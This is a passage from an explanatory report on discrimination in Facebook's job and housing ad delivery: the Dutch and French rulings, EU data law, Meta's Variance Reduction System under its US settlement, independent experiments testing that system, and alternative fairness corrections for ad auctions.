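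This reasoning might be hard to apply in some other EU countries. The EU directive on equal treatment in goods and services exempts "the content of media and advertising", so a platform could argue that the exemption covers its ads. The obvious reply is that the complaint concerns who sees an ad, not what it says. The judge in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta* drew a similar distinction when she rejected Meta's claim to immunity.

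The institute held that the experiments had established a presumption of indirect discrimination and that Meta had not rebutted it. Facebook's algorithm learns from users' clicks, so without monitoring it can reinforce stereotypes about who does which job. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute concluded that Meta has a duty of care to investigate how far this happens and take measures to neutralise it, and that Meta had not shown it had done so.

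The duty of care is the most useful part of the decision for future cases. It prevents Meta from defending a skew by saying that the software learned it from users, but it does not require Meta to show every job ad to equal numbers of men and women. It also does not specify how much stereotyping Meta must remove, so a regulator enforcing it would still have to choose a measure of fairness.

Bannor says the tests also showed differences between age groups, but the institute did not uphold the complaint about age. This may be because Dutch law bans age discrimination in work and vocational training but not in services in general.

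In guidance on recruitment software, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) warned employers that they are responsible if an algorithm they use discriminates, even by accident. An employer that pays Facebook to find applicants might therefore share responsibility for any skew in who sees the ad, although it cannot see or correct the predictions behind it.

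The institute's opinions are influential but not binding. If a company ignores one, the institute can ask a court to declare the conduct unlawful and prohibit it. It does not appear to have brought such a case against Meta. If it does, and Meta argues that its current system is necessary, the institute could point to the Variance Reduction System, which Meta already uses to narrow demographic gaps in who sees job ads in the United States.

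### The French decision

Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, brought the French complaint, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The Défenseur des droits ruled on 10 October 2025, and its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) summarises the decision without naming Meta.

The authority considered the results of the two French test ads, for a childcare job and a pilot's job, and research showing that algorithms can automate discrimination. It held that the results justified a presumption of indirect discrimination by sex. Skewed delivery harms both sexes, because men miss jobs in childcare and women miss jobs as pilots. The authority added that women may lose more if the jobs they miss are better paid.

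A platform could not answer this by pointing out that men and women see similar numbers of job ads overall, because a woman who wants to be a pilot gains nothing from childcare ads shown to other women.

The Défenseur des droits gave Meta Ireland and Facebook France three months to report what they had done to make job ads non-discriminatory, but did not prescribe a method. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. The company does not appear to have announced any changes since.

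The authority can make recommendations, but only a court can impose a binding remedy. If an organisation ignores a recommendation, the authority can issue a formal demand with a deadline, and then publish a special report naming the organisation in France's official journal. Such a report could embarrass Meta. The decision may also help anyone who sues, because the authority can submit its analysis to French courts.

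The Défenseur des droits can also obtain information from private companies. In another 2025 case, about a French platform for small online tasks, it brought in researchers to analyse the platform's algorithms. They found that workers could lose points, and therefore income, under an opaque rating system. A similar examination of Facebook's delivery system could help separate the effect of predicted clicks from the effects of competition and other causes, which test ads alone cannot do.

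### Direct or indirect?

Both authorities called the discrimination indirect, which seems odd if Meta's software uses people's sex to decide who sees a job ad. The classification affects which defences Meta has. EU law allows direct sex discrimination in recruitment only in narrow circumstances, such as when an acting role requires a woman. An ad's relevance to the user would not be enough. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the practice is justified.

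The discrimination could be considered indirect because Facebook applies the same procedure to everyone, combines sex with many other facts, and has no rule against showing women ads for mechanic jobs. It could be considered direct because two people whose records differ only by sex might get different predictions, and so see different jobs. The French authority's wording comes close to this second view. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the authority as finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender".

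Even removing sex from the inputs might not rule out direct discrimination, because EU law sometimes treats a close substitute for a protected trait as the trait itself. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. That reasoning applies much better to a single proxy that is inseparable from the trait than to many weak signals. For most delivery algorithms, indirect discrimination is therefore easier to prove, although it gives the platform more room to defend itself.

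### Limits on sensitive data

Another European approach is to restrict the data behind an ad. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation, and to genetic and some biometric data. Companies normally need explicit consent or another specific exemption to use such data. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, bans platforms from targeting ads through profiling that uses these kinds of data, even if the user agrees.

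Sex and age are not on the list, so this ban would not have stopped Facebook from using sex to deliver the ads for mechanics and childcare workers. The GDPR's general principles still apply. According to Bannor, the Dutch institute noted that these principles require companies to process data fairly and without causing discrimination.

For ethnicity and religion, the effect of the ban depends on what counts as using such data. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could involve sensitive data, because it could reveal sexual orientation. If the same reasoning covers every input that hints at ethnicity or religion, platforms could hardly use browsing history for ads. If the ban covers only obvious labels, a model can still reconstruct much the same groups from weaker signals. Bannor gives the example of location, which could steer ads for manual jobs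 towards poorer neighbourhoods.

These limits also do little to help anyone measure the resulting skew. Facebook reports the sex and age of an ad's audience, so Global Witness could measure skew by those traits but not by ethnicity or religion. American auditors inferred race from public voter registers, but European electoral registers generally do not record it, and France tightly restricts statistics on ethnic origin. An auditor could guess ethnicity from people's names, but under the 2022 ruling those guesses may count as sensitive data.

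Researchers could ask volunteers to state their ethnicity and share the ads they see, since the GDPR allows this with explicit consent. But they would need very many volunteers. Suppose an ad reaches 0.2 per cent of the majority and 0.1 per cent of a minority. Among 5,000 volunteers from each group, about ten from the majority and five from the minority would see it. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

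The DSA does provide some other evidence, because it requires the largest platforms to publish a library of the ads they show. Meta's library gives the reach of ads in the EU by age and sex. Researchers can therefore examine real job ads without buying their own, although they still need a baseline to calculate skew. The DSA also lets approved researchers request unpublished data to study risks such as discrimination, but platforms cannot supply ethnicity records they do not keep.

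The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for placing targeted job ads as high-risk. It also lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when no other data would work. It is less clear whether these rules would cover a general system such as Meta's, which delivers job ads alongside other ads.

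## What happened when Meta had to equalise the delivery of housing ads?

Meta accepted numerical targets for delivering housing ads in the United States, whereas the Dutch and French authorities told it to deliver job ads more fairly without saying how even the delivery had to be. From January 2023, for most of these housing ads, Meta had to keep the mix of people who saw the ad close to the mix of people who could have seen it. It built software called the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to do this, and met the targets in all five reviews that the Justice Department published. Outside researchers tested VRS and found that it made audiences more balanced by race, but that ads reached fewer people for the same money.

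### From a complaint to a settlement

The federal housing department, HUD, started the case, so nobody had to prove that they had missed a particular ad. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Meta, a HUD official filed a complaint in August 2018 about the targeting and delivery of housing ads on Facebook. HUD investigated and in 2019 charged the company with violating the Fair Housing Act. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, so HUD had to refer the case to the Justice Department.

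The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. It made three allegations:

- Meta let advertisers use race, sex and other protected traits to choose who could see a housing ad.
- Its Special Ad Audience tool, which found users similar to those on an advertiser's list, took such traits into account.
- Its delivery algorithms relied partly on such traits to decide who in the targeted audience would actually see the ad.

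The allegation about delivery covered even ads that a landlord had targeted at everyone in a city. The department called Meta's conduct both disparate treatment, because the company had designed algorithms that used protected traits, and disparate impact, because the algorithms affected groups differently. This was the department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

Meta denied all wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the act allowed but trivial for a company of its size. More importantly, it agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a system to narrow the gaps in delivery. If the government found the new system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would resume.

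In January 2023 the Justice Department wrote to the judge, John Koeltl, on behalf of both sides to say that they had agreed on targets. The agreement extended the settlement, and the court's oversight of it, to 27 June 2026.

Because the case never went to trial, Meta did not have to show that relevance justified the skew. The settlement required a version of statistical parity, with some tolerance, and made no allowance for one group being more interested in a particular flat than another.

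### Measuring the gap

VRS compares the people who see a housing ad with a baseline called the eligible ratio. Imana and colleagues give its formula in their 2025 evaluation of the system:

Eligible ratio of a group = ads of any kind shown to the group's eligible users in the past 30 days ÷ ads of any kind shown to all eligible users in the past 30 days

The delivery ratio describes the housing ad itself:

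Delivery ratio of a group = impressions of this ad shown to the group ÷ all impressions of this ad

Variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

Variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose a landlord's ad could go to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each of whom saw 200 ads of all kinds last month. The eligible ratio is then 50 per cent for each sex. If men receive 40 per cent of the ad's impressions and women 60 per cent, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 per cent. To match the baseline, a tenth of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men.

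The same delivery would count as perfect if each woman had seen 300 ads last month and each man 200. Women would then have received 60 per cent of all ads, so the baseline would also be 40 to 60.

The settlement's looser limit, a variance of 10 per cent, allows a fairly large gap. In the landlord's example, men receive two-thirds as many impressions as women, which would fail the four-fifths test. The stricter limit, 5 per cent, allows a split of 45 to 55, a ratio of 0.82, which would pass.

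For race, the formula adds up the differences for four groups: Black users, Hispanic users, white users and everyone else. This makes it particularly lenient towards the exclusion of a small group. Suppose Black users make up 10 per cent of the baseline. If an ad reached no Black users and their share went to white users, the variance would be ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent, and the ad would meet the looser limit. Nothing suggests that VRS produces such results, but the limit would not prevent them.

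VRS also measures sex and race separately. If the baseline were evenly balanced, an ad shown only to equal numbers of white women and Black men would show no variance on either measure, even though no Black women saw it.

### Raising and lowering bids

Advertisers must declare their housing ads, and Meta refuses to run any undeclared ones it catches. While a declared ad runs, VRS regularly counts the impressions each group has received, adds random noise to protect users' privacy, and calculates the variance.

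When another eligible user comes online, a machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower the ad's bid for that person. It bases the decision on the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but does not receive a record of the user's own race or sex. Its decision changes a multiplier in the auction formula:

Total value = advertiser bid × VRS multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality score

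In the earlier auction example, an ad with a $10 bid won the man's attention with a score of 0.21 and lost the woman's with 0.16, because the best rival ad scored 0.18. Suppose the ad is for a flat. VRS could remove the difference between these two people in either of two ways:

| | Multiplier for the man | Multiplier for the woman | Man's score | Woman's score | Who sees the ad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
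| No correction | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.16 | He does |
| Raise her bid | 1 | 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.19 | Both do |
| Lower his bid | 0.8 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | Neither does |

Lowering the man's bid takes away his chance to see the ad without giving the woman one, as raising her bid would. The variance formula treats both corrections as equally good because it uses each group's share of the impressions, not the total number. If VRS lowers a bid, the platform can spend the money it saves on showing the ad to other people, but the settlement does not require the ad to reach as many people as it would have without VRS.

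The advertiser cannot tell which correction VRS has made. Imana and colleagues note that Meta does not report the multiplier or its effect on costs to advertisers.

### The targets

The settlement does not require every housing ad to be balanced. Instead, it sets the share of ads that must stay within each limit, which it calls coverage. The Justice Department announced that the targets would rise in stages during 2023. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), two reports by the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, give these figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

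| Limit on variance | Target, May–August 2023 | Achieved | Final target | Achieved, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by sex | 87.2% of ads | 94.5% | 91.7% of ads | 95.1% |
| 5% by sex | 79.1% | 89.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% by estimated race | 76.1% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% by estimated race | 57.5% | 61.6% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets were slightly lower when Meta also counted ads with 300 to 1,000 impressions. Race was harder to balance than sex. The final targets first applied in the last four months of 2023, and Guidehouse confirmed that Meta met them.

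Meta can comply fully with the settlement and still leave many housing ads uncorrected. The settlement allows nearly a fifth of ads with more than 1,000 impressions to exceed a 10 per cent variance by race, and sets no limit on how far. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions do not count towards the targets.

The coverage figures also do not show how much difference VRS made, because Guidehouse compared them with the targets and not with what would have happened without VRS. Some housing ads would presumably have been within the limits anyway.

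### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta gave the firm a table listing each housing ad under a coded identifier, with the number of impressions for each group in the baseline and in the ad's actual delivery. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage, and its results matched Meta's exactly. The match ruled out arithmetic errors in the last step, but it was to be expected because both had applied the same formula to Meta's numbers.

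Guidehouse did not receive records of individual users or impressions. To test the earlier steps, it invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads and asked Meta to run its software on them. Guidehouse confirmed that Meta sampled eligible users without favouring any group and estimated race as Meta had said it would.

These tests also showed that sampling could make results look better than they were. In the 2023 test, the share of invented ads within 5 per cent by race was 39.2 per cent when Guidehouse used the whole eligible audience and 43.6 per cent when it used Meta's samples. This 4.4-percentage-point difference was slightly larger than the margin by which Meta met the corresponding target for its larger real ads that summer. Real ads may behave differently, and Guidehouse considered the samples large enough. By 2024 Meta was asking for larger samples and exceeding the target by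 nearly 8 points.

Guidehouse also checked the real data for weaknesses. In 2024 it found ads with unusually small samples, and others whose total impressions differed widely between the sex and race counts. It recalculated coverage as if all these ads had failed. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, the share within 10 per cent by race fell only from 83.8 to 83.0 per cent, still above the target.

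The reviewer could not check whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer had no access to Meta's internal data, did not run test ads and received no information about costs. The noise Meta adds to protect privacy also makes independent checks harder, because Meta has not published how much it adds. If an outsider got a different result, Meta could attribute the difference to the noise.

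The settlement entitled Guidehouse to any information it needed to verify compliance, and let the court resolve disputes over that information. But compliance meant only meeting the agreed percentages, so Guidehouse did not need to ask how many people each ad had reached or what landlords had paid.

### Impressions instead of people, ads instead of audiences

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could satisfy the settlement without giving anyone better access to housing ads. One reason is that variance is calculated from impressions, so showing an ad 100 times to one woman offsets showing it once to each of 100 men. A system short of female viewers could reduce the variance by showing the ad again to women who have already seen it. The researchers recommend basing variance on the number of people who see the ad instead.

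They also object that coverage counts an ad with a million impressions the same as one with a thousand, so Meta could meet the targets by correcting small campaigns and leaving the largest ones alone. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues sampled nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. They assumed that spending on opportunity ads is similarly concentrated in a few large campaigns.

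| Share of ads allowed to miss the race limit | Impressions excluded if those ads are random | Impressions excluded if they are the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (10% limit) | 19% | 78.9% |
| 39% (5% limit) | 39% | 90.3% |

The terms allow this, but the researchers do not say that Meta has taken advantage of it. Guidehouse's figures offer slight evidence that it has not. In summer 2024, 85.5 per cent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within 10 per cent by race, compared with 83.8 per cent when smaller ads were included, so the smallest ads did worse. But the published figures put an ad with 2,000 impressions in the same category as one with 2 million. The researchers want separate targets for campaigns of different sizes, which would settle the question.

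Their third criticism is that the settlement permits levelling down, because it sets no minimum for an ad's total impressions or reach. This is the only one of the three that led to an experiment.

### Testing VRS with real ads

Imana and colleagues ran two copies of each ad, one with VRS and one without. They used non-housing ads and declared one copy of each as housing, which they inferred would turn VRS on. They could not use real housing ads, because running one without declaring it would break Meta's rules.

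They chose six ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. They expected the hair product ad to go disproportionately to Black women and the golf ad to white men, creating a skew for VRS to correct. Each ad ran in three tests for race and three for sex, making 36 pairs. Every copy had a $20 budget for 24 hours and was set to seek clicks. It targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The ads averaged about 1,500 impressions each.

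The two copies in a pair went to different lists so that they would not bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers may therefore have differed between them, so the researchers repeated each test on three sets of voters.

VRS greatly reduced the skew by race:

| | Without VRS | With VRS |
|---|---|---|
| Race: tests with variance above 10% | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Race: tests with variance below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

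VRS had much less variance to correct by sex than by race. Even without VRS, variance by sex was below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 tests, and VRS reduced it further in some of them. VRS may therefore have contributed less to Meta's high coverage figures for sex than to its figures for race.

Meta does not tell advertisers the eligible ratio, so the researchers had to estimate the baseline. They used the average delivery of all their ads with VRS, which was 42 per cent Black and 45 per cent male. This is somewhat circular, since the ads with VRS were likely to be close to their own average. If VRS had moved every ad 5 points too far in the same direction, the test would not have detected it.

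A separate check makes this unlikely. Using Meta's estimates of how many people on each list had accounts, the researchers calculated that 43 per cent of the matched users were Black and 45 per cent were male, almost the same as their baseline. Ads as different as those for golf and a hair product also ended up with a similar racial mix. The evidence that VRS reduces skew by race is therefore strong, at least for ads like these.

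### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the copy with VRS reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average and cost 12.02 per cent more per person reached. Meta passed the cost of the correction on to the advertiser, and some users missed ads they would otherwise have seen.

Correcting an ad's delivery can easily raise its cost in an auction. If the ad reached fewer people in a group because other advertisers bid more for them, VRS has to outbid those advertisers to reach more of the group. If the model predicts that the group is less likely to click, each click will also tend to cost more. But the size of the increase depends on the design. In the same paper, Imana and colleagues tried dividing the budget equally between groups, which reached more people than VRS did.

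In the six tests of the hair product ad, VRS reduced the number of Black users and women who saw it, as expected for an ad whose delivery had favoured them. But in four of the tests, it also reduced the number of men or white users who saw it. In another test, far fewer people in one group saw the ad, without a matching increase in the other. The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men, which did not change their conclusions.

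Three of the four tests in which both groups lost were tests by sex. This makes sense if VRS had little to redistribute between men and women but still made the ad more expensive. These invented numbers, which assume that VRS reduces total reach by 10 per cent, illustrate the difference:

| | Without VRS | With VRS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women reached | 580 | 495 | −85 |
| Men reached | 420 | 405 | −15 |
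| Black users reached | 620 | 378 | −242 |
| White users reached | 380 | 522 | +142 |

Men's share of the audience rises from 42 to 45 per cent, but fewer men see the ad because the whole audience has shrunk. White users' share rises so much that more of them see the ad despite the smaller audience. VRS is therefore most likely to level down when an ad was already nearly balanced. Meta could reduce this risk by not applying VRS to such ads.

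The effect of lower reach depends on what the ad offers. A landlord with one flat to let will probably find a tenant whether 900 or 1,000 people see the ad. The number of homes is the same either way, and who had the chance to apply matters most. A housing scheme with many empty places might fill fewer of them, leaving people worse off. The higher cost could also lead landlords to advertise less or use other platforms, which this experiment could not measure.

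### How far the results apply

The cost figures are less certain than the reduction in skew. The researchers chose several ads because they were likely to be skewed, so these ads may have needed more correction than a typical housing ad. The budgets were also small. VRS began to take effect only after a few hours, so a month-long campaign might end up better balanced than a one-day campaign, but it would also spend more of its budget under the correction.

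Declaring an ad as housing may also do more than turn on VRS. Meta had separately set out to remove inputs related to protected traits from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit ads. If that made the models' predictions less accurate, it could account for some of the extra cost. The experiment measured the total effect of the housing label, which is what a landlord experiences, but VRS may not be the only cause of that effect.

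The race tests are also limited because the researchers inferred race from region, as in earlier audits, but did not repeat the tests with the regions reversed. Doing so would have doubled the cost, and they argue that it had made little difference before. Their lists also included only Black and white voters, while VRS has to balance four racial groups at once.

### Job and credit ads

The settlement covered only housing, but Meta chose to extend VRS to job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by declaring the hair product ad as each type in turn, again with three sets of voters.

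| How they declared the ad | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| Not declared (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

When the ad was labelled as employment or credit, variance stayed above 10 per cent and the skew was not much smaller than without VRS. One product and three sets of voters are not enough to show how Meta treats job ads in general, but the difference between the labels was large even though the ad itself was the same each time.

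Meta most likely applied weaker standards to job and credit ads, where no court required it to meet a target. It did not publish targets for these ads, so outsiders could not tell whether the system was failing or working as Meta intended. Meta tried to remove protected inputs for all three types of ad, but only the housing label brought the audience close to the baseline. This suggests that the label reduced skew mainly through VRS.

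A woman who sues over the skewed delivery of a job ad could still point to Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) as a less discriminatory alternative, but she would do better to cite the housing version.

### Meta's own account

Meta has presented VRS as part of a wider effort to prevent discrimination, not as an admission that its ads discriminated. Roy Austin Jr., then its vice-president of civil rights, said the system would "help advance the equitable distribution of ads", according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts*. He said Meta had developed it during more than a year of work with the Justice Department.

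When the settlement was announced, Meta said it wanted an ad's audience to match the eligible population by age as well as by sex and estimated race (RTTNews, *Meta, US Dept of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*). The compliance targets do not include age. The Fair Housing Act does not list age as a protected trait, which may be why the government did not insist on including it.

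Meta's account and the researchers' findings are compatible. VRS distributed ads more evenly, as Meta said it would, and the Justice Department was right to expect a substantial reduction in variance. But neither promised that more people would see housing ads, or that landlords would not have to pay for the change.

### After court oversight

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether VRS is still running.

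The public record stops well before that date. The Justice Department's case page lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last of which covers May to August 2024 and which the firm updated that December. The department's separate news page for the case, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, dates from January 2025. Five more four-month reporting periods should have ended before the settlement did, but neither page gives any results for them, so the public cannot check whether Meta kept meeting its targets.

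Meta has at least kept the label that turned VRS on. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' rules, compared the 28 June and 1 August 2026 versions of Meta's page on special ad categories and found no sentences added or removed. Advertisers still had to declare housing, employment and financial ads. But the label also limits how advertisers can target an ad, so Meta could have kept it for that purpose and switched VRS off.

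Meta has reasons both to drop VRS and to keep it. The settlement is over, so the company no longer has to meet the targets, and the federal government is trying to abandon disparate impact. VRS also makes Meta's ads less effective for the landlords who buy them. But the Fair Housing Act still applies, and if Meta dropped VRS, private plaintiffs or state officials could ask why it had abandoned a correction it had shown it could make.

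Outsiders could check whether the housing label still reduces the racial skew without waiting for an announcement, by again running matched ads with and without the label. At $20 an ad, repeating all 18 race tests would cost $720.

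## What other corrections are there, and who pays for them?

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) made the audiences for housing ads more racially balanced, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached. Other corrections would divide the cost differently. A platform can change how its auction picks a winner, and an advertiser can change its bids or divide its budget between groups.

| Correction | Who makes it | Who pays first |
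|---|---|---|
| Auction with limits on each group's share | Platform | Platform, through lower revenue |
| Bidding for parity | Advertiser | Advertiser |
| Parity rule alone | Platform | Platform, and users who no longer see the ad |
| Parity rule with a fixed number of showings | Platform | Platform, unless it raises its prices |
| Separate budget for each group | Advertiser | Advertiser |

### Changing the auction

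In the earlier example, a job ad scored 0.16 for a woman and lost to a rival at 0.18. If the platform added 0.03 to the ad's score for women, the ad would win with 0.19.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, work out how large such additions should be. Their platform earns as much as it can while keeping each group's share of an ad's audience between a lower limit, ℓ, and an upper limit, u. For ads i and groups j, the problem is:

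Maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ Pr(j) × E[φᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ]

subject to ℓᵢⱼ ≤ qᵢⱼ ÷ Σₜ qᵢₜ ≤ uᵢⱼ for every ad and group

and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 in every auction

Pr(j) is the chance that the next user belongs to group j, E means the average over possible bids, and xᵢⱼ is the chance that ad i wins the slot, given the bids. qᵢⱼ is the chance that the next user belongs to group j and sees ad i. Dividing qᵢⱼ by its sum over all groups t gives group j's share of ad i's audience. The last line means that only one ad can fill the slot.

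The remaining symbol, φ, is a "virtual bid", which economists use to calculate what an auction will earn:

φ = v − (1 − F(v)) ÷ f(v)

Here v is what the showing is worth to the advertiser, F(v) is the chance that it is worth v or less, and f(v) is the probability density at v. The virtual bid is lower than v because the winner of an auction usually pays less than it was willing to pay.

Celis and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about bids, the best auction adds a fixed number to each ad's virtual bid for each group and gives the slot to the ad with the highest total. Advertisers can still bid differently for people within a group. For example, an employer could bid more for a woman who is looking for work than for one who is not.

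The platform pays for this correction. In this type of auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Leaving virtual bids aside, the job ad with its bonus of 0.03 could have won the chance to be shown to the woman with a score of 0.15, so the employer pays roughly that, even though the rival offered 0.18. If the platform charged 0.18 instead, the employer would pay more than the chance was worth to it. Whether the platform or the employer pays for the adjustment therefore depends on how the platform sets prices.

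Celis and colleagues estimated the cost using bids that advertisers placed on Yahoo search keywords in 2002 and 2003. The data did not identify groups of users, so the researchers used each pair of related keywords to represent two groups. They kept the 3,282 pairs with the most uneven results. Even when every advertiser had to win both keywords equally often, the platform lost less than 5 per cent of its revenue, and each advertiser's share of all the slots barely changed.

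Those figures cannot predict what Facebook would lose today, but the loss could be small, because correcting a large skew costs little when a tiny difference in bids caused it. Suppose one advertiser bids $1.01 for men and $0.99 for women, while another bids $1 for everyone. The first advertiser reaches only men. Giving each advertiser half the men and half the women would cost the platform less than 1 per cent of the value of the winning bids.

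The method does not account for campaigns that start and finish at different times, and an employer could still write an ad that appeals only to men. Its constraints apply to shares of the audience, so an ad that nobody sees would satisfy them.

### Changing the bids

An advertiser may not want to wait for the platform to change its auction. Nasr and Tschantz (2019), in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, design strategies that it could use on its own. One of their rules, K-parity, limits the difference between the numbers of men's and women's slots that the advertiser has won:

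|slots won for men − slots won for women| ≤ K, after every auction

The limit applies throughout the campaign, so an auditor could check it on any day. A looser version limits the ratio between the two numbers. The four-fifths rule, for example, would allow one sex at most 1.25 slots for every slot the other gets.

To follow such a rule cheaply, the advertiser sometimes has to bid more than a showing is worth to it. Suppose it values every showing at 20 cents, and the best rival bids 21 cents for women and 5 cents for men. The winner pays the second-highest bid, K is 1, and the next three users are a woman followed by two men.

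| Strategy | Woman | First man | Second man | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parity rule | Loses | +15 cents | +15 cents | 30 cents |
| K-parity, without outbidding the rival | Loses | +15 cents | Must not win | 15 cents |
| K-parity, bidding 22 cents for the woman | −1 cent | +15 cents | +15 cents | 29 cents |

If the advertiser takes a one-cent loss on the woman, it can win the auctions for both men. But if only two men come online, the rule stops it from winning the second auction and no woman gains, so parity bidding can also level down.

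The advertiser bears the cost. In simulations by Nasr and Tschantz, the cost varied across settings but was manageable in the more realistic ones. The platform's revenue stayed about the same or rose, because an advertiser that has to win more ad slots shown to women pushes up the price of those slots.

To use the strategy, an advertiser must set its own bids and know each user's sex. Under automatic bidding, the platform sets the bids, so few advertisers on Facebook could use it.

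### When equal delivery helps nobody

A platform could instead impose a parity rule on its own delivery decisions. Baumann simulated this for 1,000 men and 1,000 women. For each person, the platform either showed an opportunity ad or used the slot for something else. Without a fairness rule, it showed the ad whenever:

chance of a click × payment for a click > value of the alternative

In one simulated scenario, men had on average a 4.8 per cent chance of clicking and women 0.5 per cent. Statistical parity cost the platform about 4 per cent of its earnings from these slots. Equalising the click rates of the men and women who saw the ad cost about 0.01 per cent. These figures depend on the invented click rates, and the simulation left out the details of the auction.

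The more worrying result came from scenarios in which other advertisers paid much more for women's attention. The platform's most profitable way to achieve parity was then to show the ad to fewer men or, when the competition for women was strong enough, to nobody.

The cosmetics firm in the earlier auction shows why. The job ad scored 0.21 for both the man and the woman, but its best rival scored 0.18 for him and 0.25 for her. If we treat the scores as dollars, showing the job ad gains the platform 3 cents per man and loses it 4 cents per woman. Suppose 100 men and 100 women like these two come online:

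| Rule | Men who see the job ad | Women who see it | Platform's gain from showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | $3.00 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Parity, with 100 showings in total | 50 | 50 | −$0.50 |

Under parity alone, the platform must show the ad to one more woman for every extra man, and it loses a cent on each pair. If the cosmetics firm's score were 0.23 instead, the platform would gain a cent on each pair and show the ad to everyone. A small change in a rival's bid can therefore determine whether parity leads the platform to show the ad to more people or fewer.

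Fixing the total number of showings prevents the worst outcome. When Baumann required the platform to show the ad as often as it would have without a fairness rule, more women saw it and fewer men did. The platform bore the cost, though it could pass it on to advertisers unless regulators stopped it. In the example, the platform loses $3.50 compared with having no rule, which is only 50 cents more than it would lose by showing the ad to nobody.

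Imana and colleagues suggest a similar minimum for VRS, so that an ad would receive at least as many impressions as it would without the system. They also suggest changing how Meta prices opportunity ads, so that the company and its advertisers share the cost. The settlement required neither change, and both would improve on it.

### Splitting the budget

An advertiser can also split one campaign into several, each with its own budget and target group. Budget splitting is easier to understand than VRS because the advertiser can see what it spends on each group. The advertiser can choose its own baseline, such as a state's population, or divide the money by language to reach more Spanish speakers.

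Imana and colleagues compared this approach with VRS, using the same six ads as in their main experiment. They divided $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a single $20 campaign with VRS for the combined audience. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women than VRS did, and cost less per person.

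This is strong evidence that the same money could have reached more people than under VRS. But the researchers acknowledge that equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. At the prices in the bidding example, $10.50 for each sex would buy 210 showings to men and 50 to women. Showing the ad equally often to men and women would require spending about four-fifths of the $21 on women, and would reduce the total from 260 showings to about 160.

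### A state agency's campaign on Google

Corpus and Koenecke tested budget splitting in the state agency's campaign for small businesses. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and advertisers can target unknown users only together with men or with women. The researchers therefore alternated between two pairs of campaigns. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men and unknown users. In the second pair, one campaign targeted men and the other targeted women and unknown users.

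Men's and women's campaigns received equal budgets for six weeks in early 2025. This table shows men's share of the impressions among users with a known label, with 99 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Targeting | Campaign seeking clicks | Campaign seeking conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (original campaign) | 55.0% (54.8–55.4) | 48.6% (48.0–49.1) |
| One gender | 52.2% (51.0–53.4) | 52.6% (50.8–54.3) |
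| One gender plus unknown users | 54.7% (53.3–56.1) | 49.4% (47.8–51.1) |

In the campaign seeking clicks, single-gender targeting removed more than half of the skew. At the scale of the original campaign, over 4,000 more women would have seen the ads. In the campaign seeking conversions, where women had received slightly more impressions, the same targeting overcorrected and produced a skew towards men.

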